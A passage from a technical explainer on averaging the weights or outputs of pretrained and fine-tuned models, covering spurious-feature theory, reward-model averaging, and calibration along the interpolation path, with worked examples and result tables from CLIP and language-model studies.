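Accuracy can still rise, because the models may be wrong on different images. In a two-class version of Proposition 1, a broken link sends a spurious point to either class with equal probability. At p = 0.9, each spurious feature is wrong 45% of the time. A model with two invariant and three spurious features is wrong only when all three spurious features are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.45³ = 90.9%.

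The average has four invariant and six spurious features. It picks the wrong class if all six spurious features are wrong and ties if exactly five are, so its accuracy is 96.1%. The entire 5.2-percentage-point gain comes from images that exactly one model gets right. On those images, the wrong model favors the wrong class by one point, while the other favors the right class by one, three or five points. The average therefore ties if the correct model's lead is one point and is right if the lead is larger.

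## Whether averaging favours shared features or different ones

If shortcuts cancel in an average, averaging helps by pooling features that only one of the two models has. In a nearly opposite explanation, averaging weights favours features the models share and weakens those that only one of them has learned. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* includes both ideas, and its three-class model shows when each holds.

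### How a product treats a shared feature

Each network in that model has two parts. A selector picks out some of the image's features, and a classifier turns them into class scores. The scores are the product of the two parts, so a feature contributes only if the selector picks it and the classifier has learned which classes it indicates.

Suppose one network uses an animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and fur. Adding the two selectors gives shape a strength of 2, and background and fur a strength of 1 each. Adding the two classifiers gives the same numbers. A weight average multiplies these sums, so shape counts 4 and the other two count 1. An output average multiplies within each network first and adds afterwards, so shape counts only 2. Turning the sums into averages means dividing by 4 and by 2:

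| Feature | Output average | Weight average |
|---|---|---|
| Shape (both networks) | 1 | 1 |
| Background (one network) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Fur (one network) | 1/2 | 1/4 |

So weight averaging doesn't make the shared feature stronger than it was in each network, but it weakens the unshared features more than output averaging does. At other mixing coefficients, weight averaging scales a feature that only the fine-tuned model has by α², while output averaging scales it by α. For a feature that only the zero-shot model has, the factors are (1 − α)² and 1 − α.

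This changes the result for the brown dog on sand, which both models and their output average misclassify as a camel, with scores of 0.6 for camel and 0.4 for dog. In the weight average, background and fur each contribute 0.6/4 = 0.15 to camel, for a total of 0.3, while shape still contributes 0.4 to dog, so the weight average correctly classifies the image as a dog. This would happen even if dog and camel were the only classes.

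### What has to be shared

Proposition 3 extends this to any number of features. Let N<sub>v</sub> be the two models' invariant features added together and N<sub>s</sub> their spurious ones, with shared features counted twice. Let m<sub>v</sub> and m<sub>s</sub> be the numbers that the models share. As before, p is the probability that a spurious feature's link to the label breaks, and F is an increasing function. Accuracy on shifted data is approximately

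output average: F( [N<sub>v</sub> + (1 − p)N<sub>s</sub>] / √(N<sub>s</sub> + 2m<sub>s</sub>) )

weight average: F( [N<sub>v</sub> + 2m<sub>v</sub> + (1 − p)(N<sub>s</sub> + 2m<sub>s</sub>)] / √(N<sub>s</sub> + 14m<sub>s</sub>) ).

A spurious feature that is counted four times adds 4² = 16 to the variance. N<sub>s</sub> already includes 2 of that, so the formula adds the remaining 14. If the models share no features, the two formulas are identical.

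For small numbers of features, counting every combination is more reliable than the approximation. If each model has two invariant and three spurious features and p is 0.9, a single model scores 86.5%, and the averages score as follows:

| Features the models share | Output average (%) | Weight average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| One invariant | 97.3 | 99.9 |
| One spurious | 94.6 | 75.5 |
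| One of each | 94.6 | 94.8 |

When the two models share an invariant feature, the weight average makes almost no errors, even though the pair then has three different invariant features instead of four. Sharing a spurious feature hurts the weight average so much that it does worse than the output average and even the single models, because the shared spurious feature now counts as much as all four invariant features together.

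With more features, sharing a spurious feature still hurts more than sharing an invariant one helps. If each model has 10 invariant and 20 spurious features, then under Proposition 3 it takes two shared invariant features to offset one shared spurious feature, and six to offset five. The paper also gives a simpler threshold, which is more lenient and doesn't follow from these formulas. In one of the paper's simulations, the models shared four of their five invariant features but only one of their 20 spurious ones. The weight average scored 99.9%, the output average 98.9% and the single models about 94%.

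The two accounts therefore mostly concern different features. A weight average does best when the models share their invariant features and differ in their shortcuts. The accounts conflict only over invariant features that just one model has learned, such as a marking that identifies a species of newt. Pooling such features helps, but a weight average keeps less of them than an output average.

Lin and colleagues argue that real models probably share many invariant features and few spurious ones, because there are few invariant features and very many spurious ones. Two networks that each learn four out of five invariant features must share at least three. If each learns 20 out of 1,000 spurious features at random, they share 0.4 on average. But networks don't learn features at random, and Lin and colleagues call their claim about overlap a conjecture.

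### From selectors to real networks

Real networks have no separate switch for each feature. To connect them to the theory, Lin and colleagues expand a two-layer network around its pretrained weights. In this expansion, averaging the weights and averaging the outputs differ only in terms that multiply a change in the lower layer by a change in the upper one. If the two models' lower layers differ by A and their upper layers by B, and the models are averaged equally, the weight average differs from the output average by −¼BA, apart from a fixed factor.

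Favouring shared features is a second-order effect, like the gap in the Taylor argument, so it is small when the models are close together. It vanishes when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, yet CLIP's mixture still beat both the pretrained and fine-tuned models on all five ImageNet shifts in that case. The effect is therefore not necessary for the gain, though it may add to it. For the mid-sized CLIP model that Zhu and colleagues tested, weight averaging beat output averaging by only 0.4 points on the shifts.

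If two networks both detect fur but use different weights to do it, averaging treats the two detectors as unshared. Networks with a common starting point are more likely to use the same weights for a shared feature.

Lin and colleagues tested this prediction on CLIP and a version of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. Averaging weights beat averaging outputs on the five ImageNet shifts, where both models have presumably learned the relevant invariant features. It did no better than averaging outputs on four datasets of scenes, car models, textures and dishes, about which fine-tuning on ImageNet teaches little. This agrees with the theory, but those four datasets also differ from ImageNet in many other ways.

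### Reward models and swapped labels

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument from two models to many, using reward models, which are language models that score another model's answers during its training. Like DiWA, WARM averages the weights of several fine-tuned models and leaves out the pretrained model.

Let u be the probability that a run learns a given feature. With very many runs, the average selector and the average classifier each give that feature a strength of u, so its strength is u² in the weight average and u in the output average. A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore outweighs one that 10% learn by 81 to 1 in the weight average, but by 9 to 1 in the output average. With only two runs, the expected strengths in the weight average are about 16 to 1. For a network with L layers, Ramé and colleagues propose a strength of u<sup>L</sup>, on the intuition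 that a feature must be present in every layer to survive. That probably overstates the effect in fine-tuned networks, where changes to single layers still have strength u in both averages.

Memorized wrong labels offer a way to test this. A network can't fit a wrong label by learning a general rule, so it has to rely on incidental details of the example, and different runs may rely on different details. If they do, averaging the weights should reproduce fewer of the wrong labels than averaging the outputs.

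The experiment used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, each with a label for the better summary. Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, fine-tuned reward models on the result and averaged them two at a time:

- On the training examples with swapped labels, the weight average reproduced the wrong label less often than the output average, and less often than its two members did on average.
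- On correctly labelled training examples, it was slightly less accurate than the output average.
- On held-out examples from the same source, it was equal or slightly better.
- On summaries from other language models, which are the shifted data here, it was better.

The order matches the theory's prediction, but the effects on shifted data are small. For the first pair of models in the paper, both members and both averages have accuracies within about a point of each other on the shifted summaries. The pattern could also have a simpler cause, since anything that undoes part of fine-tuning would tend to fit the training examples less well and new examples better, whichever features the runs share. Unlike the test with blacked-out patches on MultiColorMNIST, this experiment doesn't identify the features behind the memorized labels.

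In the same paper, averaging the weights of two reward models gave better choices among several summaries than averaging their scores, as judged by a larger reward model with separate pretraining. This was true with both clean and swapped labels. In a further test, an AI judge preferred a language model trained with the averaged weights of six reward models to one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. That result is weaker evidence about shared features, since ordinary variance reduction could also produce it.

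Ramé and colleagues describe the features that survive averaging as invariant across runs and compare this with invariance across distributions. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because every run trains on the same preferences, so a shortcut that works throughout that dataset can have u close to 1. They acknowledge that if each reward model relies mostly on a summary's length, the average probably will too.

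Agreement between a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version is somewhat better evidence. The zero-shot model learned from captioned web images and the fine-tuned model also learned from ImageNet, so a cue that helps on both datasets has worked on two distributions. However, the fine-tuned model started with all of the zero-shot model's features, including its shortcuts, so a shared feature may just be one that fine-tuning did not change.

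### Counting concepts along the path

If a mixture pools the features of both models, it might contain more features than either endpoint. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) counted features using 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts such as street, flower, swirly and pink. They took a set of directions in the image encoder's output space and measured how well an image's position along each direction predicts whether the image contains a given concept. They counted a concept as encoded if at least one direction predicted it with an average precision of at least 0.9.

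Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers the count from 674 to 530 and from 747 to 629 in two sizes of CoCa, another model that learns from images and text. For CLIP models pretrained on OpenAI's data or on LAION, a public collection of web images, the count falls gradually along the whole path from zero-shot to fine-tuned, while accuracy on the five ImageNet shifts often peaks partway along it.

Fine-tuning also lowered activation kurtosis, which measures whether a few of the numbers in the encoder's output are much larger than the rest. Kurtosis is about 3 for numbers that follow a bell curve, and about 98 when 99 out of 100 numbers are equal and one differs. It fell from 12.0 to 3.6 in the smaller CoCa model and from 15.5 to 4.6 in the larger one.

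Both measures track effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the level that its ImageNet accuracy would predict. The prediction comes from a line fitted to models trained only on ImageNet. Applied to the mid-sized CLIP results from Zhu and colleagues, the line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted gives these values:

| Model | Accuracy on the five shifts (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
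|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 58.4 | 30 |
| Weight average | 60.6 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned | 53.7 | 13 |

The mixture is the most accurate of the three on shifted data, but it exceeds its predicted accuracy by much less than the zero-shot model does, because its ImageNet accuracy is 14 points higher. A measure that tracks effective robustness can therefore fall steadily while accuracy rises and then drops. For CLIP models pretrained on two smaller datasets, YFCC-15M and CC-12M, accuracy on shifted data instead rises all the way to the fine-tuned model, while effective robustness peaks at α = 0.4. The concept count and kurtosis drop substantially only after that point.

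The best mixture has fewer of the listed concepts than the zero-shot model, which contradicts the simplest version of the pooling account, that the best mixture is best because it has the most features. A high count is also not enough for robustness. Some CLIP models pretrained on captioned ImageNet pictures encode about as many concepts as robust models do, but typically lose more than half their accuracy on the shifts.

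A more careful version of the claim is still possible, because the list covers scenes, objects, parts, textures, colours and materials, but not the fine details that distinguish dog breeds, so the count could miss features that fine-tuning adds. Lin and colleagues' argument also depends on how much the classifier relies on a concept and whether the concept is spurious, but the measure records only whether it is present.

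If each endpoint had many listed concepts of its own, pooling them should produce a bump in the middle of the curve. If averaging strongly discounted unshared features, it could instead push weakened concepts below the 0.9 threshold and produce a dip. A steady fall suggests that the fine-tuned model has few listed concepts that the zero-shot model lacks. In OpenAI's CLIP models, by contrast, 77 to 105 concepts appeared in the zero-shot model but in neither the fine-tuned model nor one trained on ImageNet alone. The fine-tuned model therefore probably does not contribute to the peak through a larger stock of general visual concepts. It could contribute finer distinctions between classes, or better use of concepts that both models already have.

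## How each model's confidence weights the average

The average of two models' scores depends on the gaps between each model's class scores, not just on which class each model scores highest. If the zero-shot and fine-tuned models disagree about an image, the average usually matches the model whose top class has the larger lead, even when each model counts for half of the average. The feature models discussed so far put both networks' scores on the same scale, but real networks may use different scales.

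### Confidence and margin

Logits are a classifier's raw scores. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. A model's confidence on an image is its largest probability, and its margin is the gap between its two largest logits.

Suppose an image shows a dog, and the two models disagree:

| Model | Dog | Cat | Cow | Margin | Confidence |
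|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Equal average | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned, logits tripled | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Equal average after tripling | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.61 |

Tripling the fine-tuned model's logits changes the average's prediction from dog to cat, even though the fine-tuned model's own predictions, and therefore its accuracy on every test set, stay the same.

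In an equally weighted output average, multiplying the fine-tuned logits by s has the same effect on predictions as raising α from 0.5 to s/(1 + s), which is 0.75 for s = 3. So if the fine-tuned model is overconfident by the same factor on every image, lowering α fully corrects for this. Confidence matters separately from α only when it varies between images or datasets.

CLIP's raw scores are inner products between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes its confidence could never exceed 0.8% without rescaling. Wortsman and colleagues therefore multiplied the zero-shot class vectors by a scaling factor that CLIP learned in pretraining. For ALIGN, they calibrated the zero-shot model on ImageNet's training images before mixing.

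### The more accurate model tends to prevail

Wortsman and colleagues examined confidence when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, so that averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the outputs. They say one model overrides the other when the two disagree and their equal mixture gives the first model's answer.

| Test set (accuracy, %) | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned classifier | Equal mixture | Overrides more often |
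|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 83.7 | Fine-tuned |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.3 | Fine-tuned |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 89.6 | Zero-shot |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 63.0 | Zero-shot |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 70.7 | Zero-shot |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 79.7 | Zero-shot |

On all six sets, the model that overrides the other more often is also more accurate. On ImageNet-V2, which closely reproduces ImageNet, this is the fine-tuned model, unlike on the other shifted sets. The zero-shot model also has the larger average margin under distribution shift, while the fine-tuned model has the larger one on ImageNet. A fixed α of 0.5 can therefore favor different models on different data, without any information about where an image came from.

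The margins and the overrides are not independent evidence, because a model prevails in an output average largely by having the larger margin. A model that overrides the other more often is also not necessarily correct when it does. On ImageNet, the equal mixture scored 1.5 points below the fine-tuned classifier, so the fine-tuned margins were larger there but not large enough for the mixture to match that classifier's accuracy.

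### Overconfidence after full fine-tuning

The balance looks much less favourable when fine-tuning changes every weight. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, a fully fine-tuned mid-sized CLIP classified 37% of ImageNet-A images correctly, but its average confidence was above 70%. The zero-shot model classified 50% correctly and was less confident, with an average confidence close to its accuracy.

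Both findings can be true, partly because margin and confidence are different measures. Suppose one model's top logit is 5 and ten other classes have logits of 3, while a second model's top two logits are 5 and 3.5, and the remaining classes have negligible probability in both models. The first model has the larger margin (2 against 1.5) but a confidence of only 0.42, compared with 0.82 for the second. Such reversals can easily occur with 1,000 classes.

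The training differed too, and this probably matters more. In the large CLIP model, fine-tuning only the classifier lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A by 1.6 points, while fine-tuning every weight lowered it by 12.3. Lin and colleagues also examined the images that only the zero-shot model gets right. For each model, they subtracted the highest probability of any wrong class from the probability of the correct class. The sum of the two models' differences was negative on average, so the fine-tuned model's wrong prediction tended to outweigh the zero-shot model's correct one. This agrees with the mixture's losses on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A among images that one endpoint gets right.

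Overconfidence doesn't prevent the gain, however, since the equal mixture of these two models still beat both on all five shifts.

### Unequal scaling in the feature model

Proposition 4 in the same paper shows how much harm unequal scaling can do, using the earlier feature model in which two networks each have two invariant and three spurious features and share none. It multiplies both the selector and the classifier of the second network by λ, which multiplies that network's scores by λ². This changes the network's confidence but not which class it predicts. If its scores were 2, 1 and 1 at λ = 1, its confidence would rise from 58% to 99% at λ = √5.

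The first network has only five features, so it can contribute at most five points. Once λ² exceeds 5, a one-point lead in the second network outweighs everything the first can add. The average then copies the second network, except when that network's two top classes tie and the first network decides between them. Its accuracy on shifted data is

1 − 2p³/27 − 5p⁶/243,

where p is again the probability that a spurious feature's link to the label breaks. At p = 0.9 this is 93.5%, compared with 97.3% for the balanced average and 86.5% for a single network. The proposition itself states only that the loss exceeds 34p³/729, or 3.4 points.

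So even the unbalanced average still beats both networks by 7 points. This gain depends on ties, which are common in this model because scores are whole numbers. Real networks' scores almost never tie exactly, though near-ties could have a similar effect. The imbalance is also easy to undo in this model. Setting α = 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.31 for λ = √5, makes the two networks' points count equally again.

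### BANG

To reduce overconfidence, Lin and colleagues change the fine-tuning and then average the weights as before. They call the method BANG, for balanced averaging, and it uses two standard techniques:

- **Label smoothing** lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to, for example, 0.9, and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the remaining classes. With a target of 1, raising the correct class's logit always lowers the loss. With a target of 0.9 and 1,000 classes, the loss is lowest when that logit is about 9.1 above the others, and it rises again beyond that.
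- **Mixup** trains the model on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

| Fine-tuning method (accuracy, %) | Fine-tuned, ImageNet | Fine-tuned, five shifts | Mixture, ImageNet | Mixture, five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.3 | 53.8 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| Label smoothing | 82.0 | 54.3 | 82.1 | 63.9 |
| Mixup | 83.0 | 56.8 | 81.5 | 64.7 |
| Both | 82.9 | 56.6 | 81.6 | 64.9 |

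With both techniques, the mixture gained 1.9 points on the shifts. About three-fifths of that came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 52.2% to 58.2%. On ImageNet, however, the mixture scored 1.3 points below its own fine-tuned model, so it no longer beat both endpoints. A lower α could produce the same pattern by moving the balance toward the zero-shot model on all data.

### Separating balance from accuracy

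BANG also improves the fine-tuned model. Mixup raised that model's accuracy on the shifts by 3.0 points, more than the 1.7 points it added to the mixture, so better calibration may not explain the mixture's gain.

Label smoothing gives a cleaner comparison. With smoothing of 0.05 and 0.20, the fine-tuned models scored 53.6% and 53.7% on the shifts, slightly below the standard 53.8%. Their mixtures, however, scored 63.6% and 63.4%, slightly above the standard 63.0%. These differences are small, and Lin and colleagues took the standard figures from Wortsman and colleagues instead of repeating the runs. Random colour changes to the training images, which did not reduce overconfidence, also produced a mixture that scored 63.4%. Flipping or rotating the images produced one that scored 63.1%.

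Lin and colleagues ran two further controls on the standard fine-tuned model. In one, they averaged the encoders equally and reduced the fine-tuned share only in the classifier, which resembles lowering the model's confidence. Accuracy under distribution shift stayed at 63.0%. They argue that this did not help because the features in the lower layers remained unbalanced.

They describe the other control as rescaling the whole fine-tuned network, and it raised accuracy to 64.1%, achieving more than half of BANG's gain. But their formula, (1 − α)θ<sub>0</sub> + αθ<sub>1</sub>, is ordinary interpolation with a tuned α, since they chose the best α between 0.2 and 0.5 separately for each shifted test set. Wortsman and colleagues' results for the same CLIP model average 63.9% when α is chosen this way.

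This control therefore shows that equal shares give the fine-tuned model too much influence on these sets, but it doesn't show that overconfidence is the cause. In the squared-error formula, the best α is below 0.5 whenever the fine-tuned model has the larger error and some mixture beats both models. Overconfidence could lower the best α further, but so could anything else that makes the fine-tuned model worse on shifted data.

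The mixture's answers provide better evidence. Averaged over the five shifts, the zero-shot model and the mixture are right while the fine-tuned model is wrong on 10.6% of images with standard fine-tuning and 13.4% with BANG. This share rose even though BANG's fine-tuned model makes fewer errors overall, which would normally leave fewer such images to correct. The mixture's total accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, so it must have lost about 0.9 points on other images. We would expect both changes if the zero-shot model now prevails more often.

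### Calibrating the two models before averaging

Averaging outputs allows a more direct correction, because dividing a model's logits by a temperature T changes its confidence without changing its predictions. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined a standard model with one trained to be more robust, for example by removing spurious features or by lightweight fine-tuning. They chose each T so that the model's average confidence matched its accuracy on held-out reference data, then averaged the two models' probabilities.

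| Accuracy over 11 shifts (%) | Reference data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust model | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated output average | 90.3 | 74.5 |

In theory, calibrated confidence makes good weights if all classes are equally common and, once the label is known, one model's output gives no further information about the other's. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given both outputs is then proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities for it. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding logits, so no other way of combining the two outputs has a lower error on reference data than adding their logits.

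For example, suppose one calibrated model gives cat a probability of 0.8 and the other gives dog 0.7. The combined odds for cat are 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1, so the answer is cat. If the second model is just as accurate but overconfident, and gives dog 0.95, the odds for cat become 4 to 19 and the answer changes to dog. If both models' logits are too large by the same factor, the answer stays the same, so overconfidence does harm only when one model is more overconfident than the other.

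As before, it is too optimistic to assume that a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version are independent. The theorem also applies only to data on which the models are calibrated, and models calibrated on reference data usually aren't calibrated on shifted data. After Lin and colleagues calibrated their fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet in this way, its confidence on ImageNet-A was still above 60%, while its accuracy was below 40%.

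Kumar and colleagues explain the gains on shifted data by the absence of the spurious features that the standard model uses. In one benchmark, the training images of bears show black bears and sloth bears, and the test images show brown bears and polar bears. A model may rely on the sloth bear's shaggy mane, which is missing from the test images. In the idealized case, its logits are then all equal, so adding them to the robust model's logits does not change the prediction. But if the spurious feature points to the wrong class on shifted data, the standard model stays confident and makes the average less accurate. On three artificial shifts of this kind, the calibrated average scored between the two models.

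They also report that averaging probabilities was somewhat more reliable on shifted data than adding logits. A probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far an overconfident model can outweigh the other. But calibration may not account for much of the improvement, since Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging outputs can ease the trade-off between accuracy on reference data and accuracy on shifted data even without calibration.

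### A different mixture for each image

*DaWin* (2024) uses confidence to set α separately for each image, without further training. It measures each model's uncertainty by the entropy of its predicted probabilities, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability, and gives the more certain model more weight in the average. For images that only the zero-shot model classifies correctly, the average is closer to the zero-shot weights.

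The fine-tuned model's confidence can be far too high on average and still help identify the images on which the zero-shot model's prediction should prevail, provided it is lower on the images the fine-tuned model gets wrong. For example, an average confidence of 70% at 37% accuracy is compatible with 90% confidence on the images it gets right and 58% on those it gets wrong.

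## Calibration along the interpolation path

Averaging the weights of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version changes the model's confidence as well as its predictions. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should correctly classify about 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. Fine-tuning often makes a model overconfident, and averaging partly corrects this. Accuracy and calibration tend to improve together, but experiments can separate the two improvements, so one explanation may not account for both.

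### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and compares the accuracy in each bin with the mean confidence there:

ECE = Σ (n<sub>m</sub>/N) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|,

where n<sub>m</sub> is the number of predictions in bin m. Here are 100 predictions in three bins:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
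|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.070 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.105. It depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin it would be 0.065, because the underconfident predictions in the first row would offset some of the overconfident ones. The ECE also doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, because it uses the absolute size of each gap.

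A low ECE doesn't make confidence informative. The model above is right 61% of the time, so if it reported 61% confidence on every image, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence couldn't be used to tell which answers to trust. In *Lipsum-FT* (2024), zero-shot CLIP (ViT-B/16) had a lower ECE on ImageNet than the fine-tuned model (0.019 against 0.034) but a much higher cross-entropy (1.18 against 0.62). Comparing ECE between studies is also risky. Another group measured 0.057 for the same kind of zero-shot model on ImageNet, three times as much, although the two accuracies differed by only 0.1 points.

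### Base and instruction-tuned language models

The most detailed measurements along the path come from language models. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) mixed base models, which have had only pretraining, with their developers' instruction-tuned versions, using the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. Instruction tuning here means all the training after pretraining that makes a model helpful and safe.

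Their main method was spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two weight vectors instead of a straight line:

θ(α) = [sin((1 − α)φ) θ<sub>0</sub> + sin(αφ) θ<sub>1</sub>] / sin φ,

where φ is the angle between the vectors. When φ is small, this is almost the same as ordinary averaging. Hu and colleagues checked the Gemma and Qwen results with straight-line mixtures and found little difference. For Gemma-3-12B at α = 0.5, the two methods gave accuracies of 44.1% and 44.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, and ECEs of 0.265 and 0.266.

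The table follows Gemma-3-12B along the arc. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length.

| α | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 |
| 0.2 | 43.9 | 0.125 | 26.6 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 40.7 |
| 0.6 | 43.8 | 0.311 | 48.2 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 0.395 | 67.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 |
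| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 |

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro peaks between the endpoints, while ECE rises steadily from the pretrained model to the tuned one. Instruction tuning raised confidence much more than it changed accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' mean confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. Extrapolating beyond the tuned model worsens both ECE and accuracy. At α = 2, Gemma-3-12B had an ECE of 0.672 and an accuracy of 11.6% on MMLU-Pro.

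Llama-3.1-8B kept much more of its calibration. On GPQA, the base model scored 31.5% with an ECE of 0.058, and the tuned model scored 29.1% with an ECE of 0.320. The mixture at α = 0.7 scored 33.0% with an ECE of 0.065, whereas a straight line between the endpoints' ECEs would give 0.241. The 1.5-point gain over the base model could be chance, because GPQA has only a few hundred distinct questions and this is the best of nine mixtures, but the fall in ECE is much too large to be chance.

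### Accuracy above both models, calibration between them

These results suggest that a mixture can be more accurate than both the base and tuned models, but usually improves calibration only relative to the tuned model. On MMLU-Pro, every Gemma and Qwen mixture in the full results had a higher ECE than its base model. A mixture that is more accurate but worse calibrated than the base model doesn't dominate it, although Hu and colleagues describe their best mixtures as dominating both models.

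Llama mixtures from α = 0.1 to 0.7 were exceptions, with slightly lower ECEs on MMLU-Pro than the base model's 0.059 and a minimum of 0.048. That could happen if the base model were a little underconfident and the tuned model overconfident, so that the two errors cancelled in between. ECE measures the size of the error but not its direction, so the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

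The size of the accuracy gain also depends on which endpoint the mixture is compared with. For Gemma-3-12B and 27B, Hu and colleagues report gains of more than 4 points on MMLU-Pro over the tuned models. The gains over the base models, which were the better endpoints, are 1.9 and 2.5 points. The gain was larger for Qwen2.5-3B, whose endpoints scored 32.1% and 32.8% while the mixture at α = 0.9 scored 37.8%.

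None of these benchmarks is strictly a distribution shift. Instruction tuning has no single reference dataset to compare them with, and the developers haven't released the tuning data, so it is unclear which questions resemble it. The results show that a mixture can beat both endpoints outside image classification, but not how mixing handles a known shift.

### What the language-model mixtures lose

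Calibration improved, but the model lost abilities that instruction tuning had added. The Llama mixture that did so well on GPQA scored 28.8% on IFEval, compared with 73.0% for the tuned model. Linear interpolation between the two original models' scores would give 53% at the same α.

Hu and colleagues found that safety also fell when they tested mixtures on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. A higher score indicates a safer model on ToxiGen but a less safe one on WMDP.

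| α | Gemma-3-12B: ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B: WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B: ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Toxicity rises as the weights move toward the base model, and most of the rise occurs near the fine-tuned model. Giving the base model 10% of the weight in the average removed about two-thirds of Gemma's ToxiGen gain and all of Qwen's. The same Gemma mixture kept nearly all of its IFEval score, so testing only instruction following would have missed the loss.

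Hu and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which is already public. Every Qwen mixture scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen, and several mixtures scored higher on WMDP than either endpoint. The WMDP result looks like the usual accuracy gain from mixing, but WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so a higher score is less safe. The base model is also the wrong comparison for anyone replacing an instruction-tuned model with a mixture, and Hu and colleagues advise thorough safety testing before doing so.

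### Zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) measured ECE on reference and shifted data for a mid-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16), its fine-tuned version and a single mixture of the two. The mixture used the α that gave the lowest ECE on ImageNet, and the shifted results are averages over the usual five sets. The last row of the table shows the fine-tuned model with its logits divided by a temperature fitted on ImageNet.

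| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet ECE | Shifted accuracy (%) | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 0.057 | 58.4 | 0.074 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.5 | 0.088 | 57.5 | 0.219 |
| Mixture | 82.0 | 0.071 | 62.4 | 0.121 |
| Fine-tuned, temperature-scaled | 81.5 | 0.046 | 57.5 | 0.126 |

As with the language models, the mixture is more accurate than either endpoint on both ImageNet and the shifted data, and its calibration lies between theirs. Fine-tuning harmed calibration much more on the shifted data, where ECE tripled, than on ImageNet.

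Mixing the weights can only recover calibration that the zero-shot model had. According to *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), the zero-shot model's calibration depends on its pretraining data. OpenAI's CLIP models were well calibrated, but versions trained on 80 million images from LAION were clearly worse calibrated than standard classifiers.

### Temperature scaling as a test

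One explanation for the improved calibration is that mixing shrinks the fine-tuned model's logits. Suppose there are two classes and the fine-tuned model's logits differ by 4, giving 98% confidence, while the zero-shot model's differ by 1 in the same direction, giving 73%. Averaging the two models' logits equally gives a difference of 2.5 and 92% confidence, the same as dividing the fine-tuned logits by 1.6.

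Temperature scaling tests this explanation, because it rescales the logits without changing the model's answers. In the CLIP results, one fitted temperature lowered the ECE on shifted data from 0.219 to 0.126, almost as far as mixing did, and on ImageNet it did better than mixing. But accuracy on the shifts stayed at 57.5%, 4.9 points below the mixture. Rescaling a finished model can therefore repair calibration about as well as mixing, but it can't explain why the mixture gives better answers. (Rescaling one endpoint before mixing is another matter, because a mismatch in confidence gives one model too much influence, as *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also points out.)

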